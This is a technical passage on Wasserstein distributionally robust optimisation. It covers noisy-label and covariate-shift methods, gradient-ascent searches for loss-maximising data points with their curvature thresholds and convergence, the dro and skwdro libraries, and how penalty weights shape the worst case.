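If inputs stay fixed, one can estimate $P(y \mid x)$ first and then put a Wasserstein ball around the estimate. *Conditional Risk Minimization with Side Information* (2025) calls this "predict-then-robustify" and treats it as a baseline. Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply the idea to data labelled by unreliable annotators. Let $\tilde y$ be the annotators' labels for input $x$, and let $\hat P(y \mid x, \tilde y)$ be the estimated distribution of the true label. They minimise

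$$E_{x, \tilde y}\Big[\sup_{Q:\; W(Q,\, \hat P(y \mid x, \tilde y)) \le \rho} E_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)]\Big].$$

With a label cost of $\kappa$, the opponent can move up to $\rho/\kappa$ of the probability at each input to the label with the highest loss. Suppose there are two classes and the loss is one minus the probability that the model gives the true label. The model's best response is then to predict a class with certainty if its estimated probability is at least $1/2 + \rho/\kappa$, and to give each class 50% if neither estimate is that high. If $\rho/\kappa = 0.1$, the threshold is 60%, so the model should predict a class with certainty when its estimated probability is 65%, but not when it is 55%.

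The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier briefly on the annotators' majority votes.
2. Keep the examples with the lowest losses, whose labels are probably correct, and count how often annotators give each answer for each class.
3. Combine these frequencies with the classifier's predictions, using Bayes' rule, to estimate the true label's distribution for every example.
4. Assign a label only where the most likely class is sufficiently more probable than the second.
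5. Train on these labels with the robust loss, adjust the penalty weight, and repeat from step 3.

Two classifiers train in parallel, and each uses labels derived from the other's predictions. In training, Guo and colleagues share the label budget across examples instead of giving each example its own limit, so they don't have to optimise $\gamma$ separately for every input.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using five simulated annotators with different average error rates. The table gives test accuracy.

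| Data | Annotators' error rate | Training on majority votes | Best rival | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 76.1% | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 69.7% | 81.3% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 54.2% |

Ordinary training on correct labels reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.8% on CIFAR-100. The method did better than this on CIFAR-100 even with a fifth of its labels wrong, so tolerance of label errors can't explain all of its advantage. Some of it may come from training two networks together.

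The method needs only the annotators' answers, not correct labels. The ambiguity set places no smoothness condition on $P(y \mid x)$, so the opponent can change the labels of two nearly identical images in different ways. The estimate at the centre of the set is less flexible. Any smoothness it has in $x$ comes from the classifier, and its simple counting step assumes that annotators' errors depend on the true class but not on the image.

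### Intersecting two Wasserstein balls

The estimate of $P(y \mid x)$ is least reliable at inputs far from the training data, which are the ones that covariate shift makes more common. Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, therefore use two estimates. One averages the labels of nearby training points, and the other fits a model with a fixed form, such as a linear regression. At a new input $x$, the ambiguity set contains the label distributions close to both:

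$$\big\{Q:\; W_p(Q, \hat P_1(y \mid x)) \le \rho_1(x), \quad W_p(Q, \hat P_2(y \mid x)) \le \rho_2(x)\big\}.$$

Suppose the first estimate puts all its probability on a label of 10 and the second on 14, and both radii are 3. With cost $|y - y'|$, the first ball allows average labels from 7 to 13 and the second from 11 to 17, so their intersection allows only 11 to 13. If both radii were below 2, no distribution would lie in both balls.

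Both estimates require labelled data from the original population but only one unlabelled input from the new one. The local average works if $P(y \mid x)$ varies smoothly and there are enough training points near $x$. The regression can extrapolate further, but only if its form is right. Wang and colleagues assume $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both populations, so their set allows for errors in estimating it but not for real conditional shift.

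### Uncertainty in both parts

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the designer has labelled data from a source population and unlabelled inputs from the target population. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives each kind of shift its own radius. Let $\hat P_1, \dots, \hat P_K$ be $K$ estimates of the conditional distribution from different parts of the source data, and let $\hat P^{\text{target}}_X$ be the sample of target inputs. The ambiguity set contains every joint distribution that satisfies

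$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^K \beta_k \hat P_k(y \mid x), \qquad \|\beta - \bar\beta\|_2 \le \rho_y, \qquad W_\infty\big(P_X, \hat P^{\text{target}}_X\big) \le \rho_x.$$

The weights $\beta_k$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and in the experiments $\bar\beta$ weights every estimate equally. The opponent can give some conditional estimates more weight than others and can move each target input by a distance of up to $\rho_x$, measured between a network's features.

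When there is only one source dataset, the method draws ten random subsamples and fits a logistic regression to each, using features from one shared network. The method assumes that the mixture of these regressions comes close to the target's true conditional distribution, which is a strong assumption if all ten rely on the same misleading feature.

The search for the worst case also assumes smoothness, because it moves a point's features but keeps the label probabilities computed at the original input, as under an infinite label cost. The resulting objective is not always an upper bound on the worst-case loss, although the paper presents it as one. For example, if a classifier gives the same prediction everywhere, moving features with fixed label probabilities never changes its loss, even though its actual loss would rise at inputs where that prediction is more often wrong. The bound holds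 if the label probabilities stay constant within $\rho_x$ of each target input.

One experiment used three datasets in which an irrelevant feature predicts the label: the background in Waterbirds, gender in the CelebA face photographs, and colour in a version of MNIST. The target was the minority group in which this relationship fails, and the table gives accuracy on that group. Group DRO, a competing method, minimises the worst average loss over known groups.

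| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO, source data only | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Separate radii for inputs and conditionals | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Group DRO, with labelled target data | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

On the first two datasets, the method performed nearly as well as Group DRO with labelled target data. On coloured MNIST it still failed almost completely, as expected if training on any subsample makes the model rely on colour. The method is also not fully unsupervised, because it used ten labelled target examples per class to choose the radii. The competing methods used the same number to choose their settings.

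### Separate costs for moving and reweighting

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, instead divide shifts into moved data points and changed weights. They fix a loss $r$ and find the smallest perturbation that reaches it, whereas the usual approach fixes a radius and finds the worst loss. The survey *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes such measures as easier to interpret because they don't require choosing the size of the ambiguity set in advance. Earlier versions measured only reweighting, using KL divergence.

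For a sample of $n$ points, the problem is to choose new positions $z_i$ and relative weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\theta_1 w_i\, c(z_i, z_{0,i}) + \theta_2\, \varphi(w_i)\Big]$$

subject to an average weight of 1 and a weighted average loss of at least $r$. Here $\theta_1$ is the price of moving, $\theta_2$ is the price of reweighting, and $\varphi$ is convex with $\varphi(1) = 0$. The cost $c$ is squared distance on inputs and infinite for changing a label. An infinite $\theta_1$ leaves only reweighting, and an infinite $\theta_2$ leaves only movement.

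With the KL version, $\varphi(w) = w \log w - w + 1$, the solution has the form

$$z_i = \arg\max_z \big\{h\,\ell(\theta; z) - \theta_1\, c(z, z_{0,i})\big\}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\theta_2}\max_z \big\{h\,\ell(\theta; z) - \theta_1\, c(z, z_{0,i})\big\}\Big),$$

where the multiplier $h$ is set so that the loss reaches $r$. Dividing the first expression by $h$ gives the usual search for a worst-case point, with penalty weight $\theta_1/h$. Points that can reach a high loss at a low transport cost then receive more weight.

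The conference version, *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024), shows the effect of the two penalties on a logistic regression with 100 points in each of two classes. The target was to raise the loss from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Price of moving, $\theta_1$ | Price of reweighting, $\theta_2$ | Cheapest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.2 | A few points near the decision boundary receive most of the extra weight |
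| 0.2 | Infinite | Many points move far |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Points move moderately and the weight is less concentrated |

Reweighting can produce the pure covariate shift in the two-point example even though the label cost is infinite. Multiplying the weight at $(1, 1)$ by 1.4 and the weight at $(0, 0)$ by 0.6 raises $P(x = 1)$ to 0.7. With $\varphi(w) = (w - 1)^2$, the penalty is $0.16\,\theta_2$.

But $\theta_2$ penalizes more than covariate shift, because each weight applies to an input and its label together. If a tenth of the points at $x = 1$ had label 0, the opponent could raise the weight of just those points and so change $P(y \mid x = 1)$. The weights would have to depend on $x$ alone to prevent this. The opponent would then favour inputs with a high average loss over their possible labels. Estimating that average requires either several labels for the same input or an assumption that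 it varies smoothly with $x$.

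## Finding loss-maximising points by gradient ascent

A penalised stress test needs one search for each data point or, in classification, one for each pair of data point and candidate label. Some linear models have closed-form answers, but for a neural network the tester has to search numerically. The usual method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the point a small step in the direction that raises the objective fastest.

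### The algorithm

For a data point $z_0$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$h(\theta, z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0).$$

The search goes as follows:

1. Start at $z = z_0$.
2. Compute $\nabla_z h$, the gradient of loss minus weighted cost with respect to the data point.
3. Replace $z$ with $z + \eta \nabla_z h$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until the gradient is close to zero.
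5. Record the final point $\hat z$, its loss and its transport cost.

Gradient ascent does not work on a loss that counts errors, because that loss is flat except where it jumps. In the three-person example, every gradient is zero, so none of the data points move. Testers therefore run ascent on a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, and count errors afterwards.

A stress test ends at step 5. Training adds an update of the model at the point found,

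$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; \hat z),$$

and then moves on to another data point. Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps per example in their experiments, and their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

Volpi and colleagues alternate between training and altering images in longer phases, adding the altered images to the dataset beside the originals. In later rounds, the search may start from an image altered in an earlier round, and the cost is measured from that starting image. With a half-squared cost, two successive moves of length $d$ in the same direction cost $d^2$ in total, while a single move of length $2d$ would cost $2d^2$. Images can therefore move further over several rounds than the penalty weight suggests.

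### Why the model update can hold the point fixed

The update treats $\hat z$ as a constant, although changing the model also changes its worst-case point. Let $z^*(\theta)$ be the exact maximiser, so that $\phi_\gamma(\theta) = h(\theta, z^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\phi_\gamma}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz^*}{d\theta}.$$

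At an unconstrained maximum, $\partial h/\partial z = 0$, so the second term vanishes. If the cost does not depend on $\theta$, the first term is $\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z^*)$. This result is a case of the envelope theorem.

The earlier regression example confirms it. With $w = 2$ and weights $\gamma_x = 4$ and $\gamma_y = 2$, the data point $(1, 1)$ moves to $x = 2$, $y = 0$. At this new point, the derivative of the loss $\tfrac12(wx - y)^2$ with respect to $w$ is $(wx - y)x = 8$. Differentiating the closed form of the surrogate, $r^2/(2 - A)$, also gives 8.

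Volpi and colleagues' feature cost depends on $\theta$, so the exact gradient has an extra term, $-\gamma\nabla_\theta c$, which their formula omits. They describe their procedure as heuristic.

The gradient can also be far from any correct one when the search stops at a nearly optimal point, as Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) warn in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems*. Suppose that $\theta$ is a single number and a data point has only two possible destinations, with penalised values $\theta$ and $-\theta$, so the surrogate is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0.001$, the second destination's value is only 0.002 below the maximum, but its slope is $-1$ instead of 1, so the update moves $\theta$ the wrong way.

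### The curvature threshold

Such ties cannot occur if $h$ has a single peak. Sinha and colleagues show that a large enough penalty guarantees one when the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the data point, which means that

$$\|\nabla\ell(z') - \nabla\ell(z)\| \le L\|z' - z\|.$$

The loss then rises above its tangent plane at $z$ by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|z' - z\|^2$. Suppose also that the cost is 1-strongly convex, so that it rises above its own tangent plane by at least $\tfrac12\|z' - z\|^2$. The cost $\tfrac12\|z - z_0\|^2$ does so exactly. Subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost from the loss gives

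$$h(z') \le h(z) + \nabla h(z)\cdot(z' - z) - \frac{\gamma - L}{2}\|z' - z\|^2.$$

If $\gamma > L$, the last term makes $h$ fall without limit far from the data, so a maximum $z^*$ exists. If the gradient is zero at some point, the inequality implies that $h$ is strictly lower everywhere else. The maximum is therefore unique, and gradient ascent cannot converge to any other point.

The speed of convergence is easiest to prove for the cost $\tfrac12\|z - z_0\|^2$ with step size $1/\gamma$. An ascent step then simplifies to

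$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \tfrac1\gamma\big(\nabla\ell(z) - \gamma(z - z_0)\big) = z_0 + \tfrac1\gamma\nabla\ell(z).$$

The maximum satisfies $z^* = z_0 + \tfrac1\gamma\nabla\ell(z^*)$, so subtracting the two equations gives

$$\|z_{\text{new}} - z^*\| = \tfrac1\gamma\|\nabla\ell(z) - \nabla\ell(z^*)\| \le \tfrac{L}{\gamma}\|z - z^*\|.$$

Each step reduces the distance to the maximum to at most a fraction $L/\gamma$ of its previous value, which is called linear convergence. Ten steps leave at most 0.1% of the initial distance when $\gamma = 2L$, but may leave up to 39% when $\gamma = 1.1L$. With a shorter step $\eta$, the fraction left after each step is at most $1 - \eta(\gamma - L)$.

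The cost $\|z - z_0\|^2$ has twice the curvature of $\tfrac12\|z - z_0\|^2$, so it halves the threshold to $L/2$. Volpi and colleagues include the half, while Sinha and colleagues leave it out in their experiments. The threshold also depends on whether the loss includes a half. If only the input can change in the regression example, the threshold for $\gamma_x$ is 2. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same kind of regression with no half in the loss and a half in the cost, which gives a threshold of $2w^2 = 8$. A penalty weight copied from one paper to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of four.

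Comparing $\gamma$ with $L$ can also be too strict when the weights differ. When both the input and the label can change, the regression loss has $L = w^2 + 1 = 5$, so two equal weights must exceed 2.5. The weights (4, 2) fail this test because 2 is below 2.5, but the objective is still concave, since $A = 1.5$ is below its limit of 2.

For a deep network, $L$ is usually unknown. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the matrix of second derivatives at each training point, though this shows the curvature only near that point. On MNIST, with $\gamma$ equal to 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, they found the problem strongly concave for 98% of the training data. When they halved $\gamma$, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data.

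No penalty weight guarantees a single maximum for a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, t)$. The slope of such a network jumps, so $L$ is infinite. For example, the loss $|x|$ is a sum of two ReLUs. From $x_0 = 0$, the objective $|x| - \gamma x^2$ has two equal maxima at $\pm 1/(2\gamma)$, which move closer together as $\gamma$ grows but never merge. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units. In their test on two classes separated by a circular gap, training with exponential linear units gave a symmetric boundary, while training with ReLUs gave a lopsided one.

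### Convergence of training, and a hardness result

For smooth losses, Sinha and colleagues also prove that the full training loop converges. Let $F(\theta)$ be the average surrogate, and suppose each search ends within $s$ of the maximum of $h$. With a Euclidean norm, $\gamma > L$ and a suitable constant step size for the model, $T$ updates satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T E\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2 \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8 L_\phi \Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma - L}\,s, \qquad L_\phi = L_{\theta\theta} + \frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\gamma - L}.$$

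Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient from one data point, and $\Delta$ bounds how far $F$ starts above its lowest value. The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta z}$ bound how fast the model's gradient changes with the model and with the data point, respectively, and $L_{z\theta}$ bounds how fast the data gradient changes with the model.

More training shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from inexact searches. Halving the gap between $\gamma$ and $L$ doubles the second term. The theorem shows only that the gradient becomes small on average, so training may end at a local minimum or a saddle point. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, training approaches the best model at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

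Sinha and colleagues also prove that, without smoothness, finding the highest loss can be NP-hard: it is for feedforward ReLU networks with some parameters when the inputs can change anywhere within a box. The proof builds on work by Guy Katz and colleagues. It turns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a given formula, into the question of whether some perturbation raises the loss above a given level. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can quickly answer this question for every such network.

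The result concerns the hardest networks, so ascent may still do well on a typical one. It also concerns a box with no penalty ($\gamma = 0$), so it does not establish how hard the problem is when $\gamma$ is large.

### Fifteen steps on the regression example

When the loss is quadratic, the error of gradient ascent splits into independent components, one for each principal direction of curvature. Each step multiplies a component by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the downward curvature of $h$ in that direction. At weights (4, 2), the curvatures are 1.44 and 5.56. With $\eta = 0.2$, the multipliers are 0.71 and −0.11, and the slower component shrinks to 0.6% of its initial size after 15 steps. At weights (3, 2), the smaller curvature is 0.44, so its multiplier is 0.91 and 25% of that component remains after 15 steps.

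| | Weights (4, 2) | Weights (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case point $(x, y)$ | (2, 0) | (5, −2) |
| Point after 15 steps | (1.99, 0.01) | (4.01, −1.22) |
| Loss at the worst-case point | 8 | 72 |
| Loss after 15 steps | 7.93 | 42.6 |
| Highest loss minus charge | 2 | 6 |
| Loss minus charge after 15 steps | 2.00 | 5.65 |

With $\gamma_y = 2$, a weight of $\gamma_x = 3$ is close to the threshold of 2.67. After 15 steps, the objective is only 6% below its maximum, but the loss is 41% too low. This is because the objective is almost flat near its maximum, while the loss and the charge are still rising steeply. A tester who watches only the objective may therefore stop too early and understate the worst-case loss. The gradient used for the model update is also too small at this point, at 37 instead of 60. Reaching the accuracy of the first run would take about 55 steps.

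A fixed number of steps can be even more misleading below the threshold. At weights (2, 2) the surrogate is infinite, but 15 steps return a finite loss of about 2,670. The problem is visible in the gradient, which by then is 15 times as large as at the start. But a small gradient doesn't prove convergence, because the maximum can be as far away as $\|\nabla h\|/m$, where $m$ is the smallest curvature. At weights (3, 2) the final gradient is only 0.55, but the maximum is still 1.26 away.

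### Step size, starting point and valid inputs

Gradient ascent overshoots the maximum by more at each step if the step size is above 2 divided by the largest curvature. At weights (4, 2) this limit is 0.36. A higher penalty adds curvature, which lowers the limit. At weights (10, 10) the curvatures are 15 and 20, so a step size of 0.2 multiplies the errors by −2 and −3 and the search diverges. This happens even though the weights are far above the threshold and the maximum is easy to find with shorter steps. A tester who tries several penalty weights should therefore adjust the step size for each. A natural choice is $1/\gamma$ for a half-squared cost and $1/(2\gamma)$ for a squared one.

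Gradient ascent can start at the data point unless the gradient there is zero. This happens when the regression model fits a record exactly, and ascent then leaves the record unchanged. That result is correct when the penalty is above the threshold, but below it the surrogate is infinite and the search still returns the original record. Adding a small random displacement before the first step avoids this.

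When the objective has several local maxima, the tester can run the search from several random points near $z_0$ and keep the result with the highest loss minus cost. Every run must use the cost of moving from $z_0$, not from the random starting point. More restarts make the search more likely to find the global maximum, but the tester still can't be certain that it has.

Inputs also have to stay valid. For example, pixel values must stay within a fixed range, and a person's age cannot be negative. After each step, the tester should move the point to the nearest valid one, which for simple ranges means clipping each coordinate. If the valid set is convex and $\gamma$ is above the threshold, there is still only one maximum, and the convergence bound still holds because this projection never increases the distance between two points.

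Clipping only at the end gives a worse answer than clipping at every step. Suppose $x$ cannot exceed 1.5 in the regression example with weights (4, 2). Clipping at every step gives (1.5, 0.33), where loss minus charge is 1.67. Clipping the unrestricted answer gives (1.5, 0), where loss minus charge is only 1.5, because the label never adjusts to the limit on the input. For whole-number columns, such as household size, the tester must round the result and then recompute its loss and transport cost.

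### Ascent within a fixed ball

Projected gradient ascent, the standard attack in adversarial training, replaces the penalty with a limit of $\varepsilon$ on how far each point can move. Each iteration moves the point in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then projects it back into the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original. The step follows the gradient under the Euclidean norm, while under the maximum norm it moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The fast gradient method takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$.

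With a continuous loss, the limit keeps the worst case finite without any condition on $\gamma$. But it adds no curvature, so even the regression example has two local maxima in a ball, whereas the penalised problem has one. When $\varepsilon = \sqrt2$, the distance from the original point to the worst-case point at weights (4, 2), ascent from the data point ends at a loss of 8.66. This is above the 8 of the penalised search because the ball treats input and label changes equally, while the penalty penalises input changes more heavily. The second local maximum, on the opposite side of the ball, has a loss of only 2.34, and about 30% of starting points drawn uniformly from the ball lead there.

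This advantage disappears below the curvature threshold, where Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a heuristic like the others. To compare the methods fairly, they gave each iterative method 15 steps and set $\varepsilon^2$ equal to the average squared distance that points moved under the penalty.

### Averaging over sampled perturbations

One can also replace the search with random sampling. In Sinkhorn DRO, Wang and colleagues add an entropy term with weight $\tau$ to the transport cost, which penalises plans that concentrate probability on single destinations. The surrogate becomes a soft maximum,

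$$\phi_{\gamma,\tau}(z_0) = \gamma\tau \log E_{z \sim Q}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta; z)}{\gamma\tau}\Big)\Big],$$

where $Q$ has a density proportional to $\exp(-c(z, z_0)/\tau)$. For a half-squared Euclidean cost, $Q$ is a normal distribution around the data point with variance $\tau$ in each coordinate. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the expression approaches the ordinary surrogate.

The tester draws many points from $Q$, computes their losses and puts the losses into the formula. To generate altered data, the tester resamples these points with probability proportional to $\exp(\ell/(\gamma\tau))$. This needs no gradient with respect to the data, so it works with ReLU networks and with losses that count errors. The worst-case distribution is continuous when $Q$ is. Wang and colleagues consider this more realistic for many applications than the discrete distribution of ordinary Wasserstein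 DRO.

For a linear loss with slope $w$, the soft and ordinary surrogates are equal, and the worst-case distribution is a normal distribution around the ordinary worst-case point. Sampling may still miss that point. In one dimension with $w = 2$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the worst-case point is 1 away from the data point, and the surrogate exceeds the original loss by 1. The samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the furthest of 1,000 in the harmful direction is typically about 0.32 away, where the loss is 0.65 higher. The estimate cannot exceed the highest sampled loss, so it usually understates the true rise by more than a third. With $\tau = 1$ the samples easily reach the worst-case point, but the altered data contain a lot of random noise.

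Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, apply smoothing to a fixed ball by sampling uniformly inside it. They illustrate the method on a small one-input network whose loss has many local maxima between −5 and 5, using a grid of 10,000 points. An equally fine grid in ten dimensions would need $10^{40}$ points. They also note that entropic smoothing can cause numerical errors when the smoothing is slight. A quadratic penalty is more stable but requires an extra one-dimensional search for each data point.

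Smoothing also allows convergence proofs that don't require $\gamma$ to be above the curvature threshold. Liu and colleagues' 2025 smoothing framework needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ model updates and $1/\epsilon^6$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to make a generalised gradient as small as $\epsilon$. Sinha and colleagues' bound also implies about $1/\epsilon^4$ updates for an ordinary gradient, but only if the searches are accurate enough and $\gamma$ is above the threshold.

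### What the dro and skwdro libraries compute

The Python library dro implements much of this for training. It combines 14 versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with several kinds of model (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *DRO*). It uses convex solvers instead of ascent for linear and kernel models, and approximate methods for neural networks and tree ensembles. The package's page (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *dro*) lists Wasserstein and Sinkhorn versions for neural networks, both trained by gradient descent. The function `worst_distribution`, which returns the worst-case data, is available only for linear models. For Wasserstein sets, it uses the approximate construction of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues.

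According to the library's description of its label parameter $\kappa$, labels cannot change when $\kappa = 0$. But the accompanying formula adds $\kappa|y|$ to the norm of the change in $x$, which would make label changes free when $\kappa = 0$. It is safest to check the behaviour on a tiny dataset before relying on it.

The other library, *skwdro* (Vincent, Azizian and colleagues, 2024), is specific to Wasserstein DRO. It wraps a loss written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, and the user supplies a radius instead of a penalty weight. The core of the library smooths the robust objective with an entropy term so that it can handle many kinds of model (Vincent, Azizian and colleagues, 2026, the published version). Its documentation also lists dedicated solvers for linear and logistic regression and for newsvendor and portfolio problems.

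The wrapper returns a robust loss for training, not a set of altered records. A tester who wants altered records for a neural network can write the ascent loop in a few lines of PyTorch and record the gradient at the last step to check whether the search has converged.

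## How the result depends on the penalty weights

The same model and data can produce mild or absurd changes, depending only on the penalty weights. Simple formulas predict the result when the weights are large. Near the curvature threshold, lowering a weight slightly can multiply the loss.

### Large weights

When $\gamma$ is large, points move only a short way, and over a short distance a smooth loss is nearly linear. The formulas for a linear loss therefore hold approximately, with the gradient $\nabla\ell$ at the data point in place of $w$. For the cost $\|z - z_0\|^2$,

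$$\text{displacement} \approx \frac{\nabla\ell}{2\gamma}, \qquad \phi_\gamma - \ell \approx \frac{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{4\gamma}, \qquad \text{achieved radius} \approx \frac{E\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{4\gamma^2}.$$

Halving $\gamma$ doubles each displacement and so quadruples the radius, because the radius is an average of squared distances. If the gradient of the loss is $L$-Lipschitz and $\gamma > L/2$, the gain $\phi_\gamma - \ell$ lies between $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(4\gamma + 2L)$ and $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(4\gamma - 2L)$.

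With the cost $\tfrac12\|z - z_0\|^2$, the displacement is about $\nabla\ell/\gamma$ and the gain is about $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2\gamma)$. Volpi and colleagues use this cost but give the gain as $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/\gamma$. The missing factor of two is a slip, since they derive the bounds $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2(\gamma \pm L))$ in their proof.

They also work out the gain for a classifier whose loss is the negative log-probability of the label. Let $\theta_j$ be the final layer's weight vector for class $j$ and $p_j$ the predicted probability of that class. With distances measured between features, the gain is roughly

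$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big\|\theta_y - \sum_j p_j\theta_j\Big\|^2.$$

It is close to zero when the model is confident in the correct label, so such points hardly move.

In the regression example, the approximations become less accurate as $\gamma$ falls toward 3. The model predicts $2x$ for a data point at $x = 1$, $y = 1$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the penalty weights are $\gamma_x = \gamma$ and $\gamma_y = \gamma/2$. Then $x$ rises and $y$ falls by exactly $1/(\gamma - 3)$, whereas the approximation gives $1/\gamma$. Halving $\gamma$ from 48 to 24 makes the achieved radius 4.6 times larger, close to the predicted factor of four. Halving it from 12 to 6 makes the radius nine times larger.

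Some transport costs are zero up to a distance $\varepsilon$ and penalise only the excess. With these costs, the surrogate approaches the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of the point, instead of the original loss, as $\gamma$ grows. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bound the difference between the surrogate and this worst loss. If the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance and the penalty is $\gamma$ times the square of the excess, the difference is at most $G^2/(4\gamma)$.

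### The penalty weight as the value of extra radius

The optimal penalty weight $\gamma^*$ is the slope of the worst-case loss $V(\rho)$ at radius $\rho$, which is the rate at which the loss grows as the radius increases. Where the curve has a corner, several weights are optimal. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the more general fact that every optimal weight is the slope of a line that touches the curve at $\rho$ and never falls below it.

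In the regression example with $\kappa = 0.5$,

$$V(\rho) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{6\rho}\big)^2.$$

At $\rho = 1.5$ the loss is 8 and its slope is 4, which is the penalty weight that produces this radius. Raising the radius to 1.6 adds about 0.4 to the loss. Because $\gamma$ measures loss per unit of transport cost, a tester who multiplies the loss by 10 must also multiply $\gamma$ by 10 to get the same altered data.

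Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, find the initial rise of the curve for smooth losses in general. If the cost is a distance to the power $p > 1$, then for small $\rho$

$$V(\rho) \approx V(0) + \rho^{1/p}\,\big(E\|\nabla\ell\|_*^q\big)^{1/q}, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

For a squared Euclidean distance, the rise is $\sqrt{\rho\,E\|\nabla\ell\|^2}$. Minimizing the large-$\gamma$ expression $\gamma\rho + E\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(4\gamma)$ over $\gamma$ gives the same value. A tester can therefore estimate the effect of a small shift from one gradient per data point, without running gradient ascent.

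The first-order estimate is too low for larger shifts if the loss curves upwards. In the regression example, it gives 3.5 instead of 8 at $\rho = 1.5$ because it ignores the curvature of the loss. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives a second-order correction for such effects. In a numerical example from that paper, the first-order estimate deviated significantly once the radius, measured as an unsquared distance, exceeded 0.25. This threshold is specific to the functions in that example.

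Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, apply the first-order formula to image classifiers with fixed labels. For squared Euclidean distance, the approximate worst case moves each image by

$$\sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{\nabla\ell}{\sqrt{E\|\nabla\ell\|^2}}.$$

Images with steep losses move furthest, and many of these may already be misclassified. Moving a misclassified image further raises the loss but causes no new error. Bai and colleagues therefore use a loss that is zero for misclassified images. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, attacks using this loss reduced accuracy more than attacks using the usual loss.

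Bartl and colleagues also show that, to first order, robust training does not improve on the best of the ordinary minimisers. The best parameters change in proportion to $\rho^{1/p}$, but the resulting gain in worst-case loss is of smaller order. So when the ordinary optimum is unique and the shift is small, stress-testing the ordinary model gives nearly the lowest worst-case loss that any parameters could achieve. A large network may have many settings that fit the data equally well, and these can differ in $E\|\nabla\ell\|^2$, so the choice among them can affect the worst-case loss even to first order.

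### Near the threshold

The slope of $V$ in the regression example is $3 + \sqrt6/(2\sqrt\rho)$. It approaches 3 as the radius $\rho$ grows but never reaches it, so every large radius has a penalty weight just above 3. A radius of 1.5 corresponds to $\gamma = 4$, and a radius of 150 corresponds to $\gamma = 3.1$.

Lowering one weight alone has a similar effect. The table keeps $\gamma_y = 2$ and changes only the price of moving the input.

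| $\gamma_x$ | $\delta_x$ | $\delta_y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 72 |
| 2.8 | 10 | −7 | 392 |
| 2.5 | No limit | No limit | Infinite |

The label changes more as $\gamma_x$ falls, although its own price stays the same, because a larger input change makes a label change more damaging. Substituting $\gamma_y = 2$ into the earlier solution gives

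$$\delta_x = \frac{4/3}{\gamma_x - 8/3}.$$

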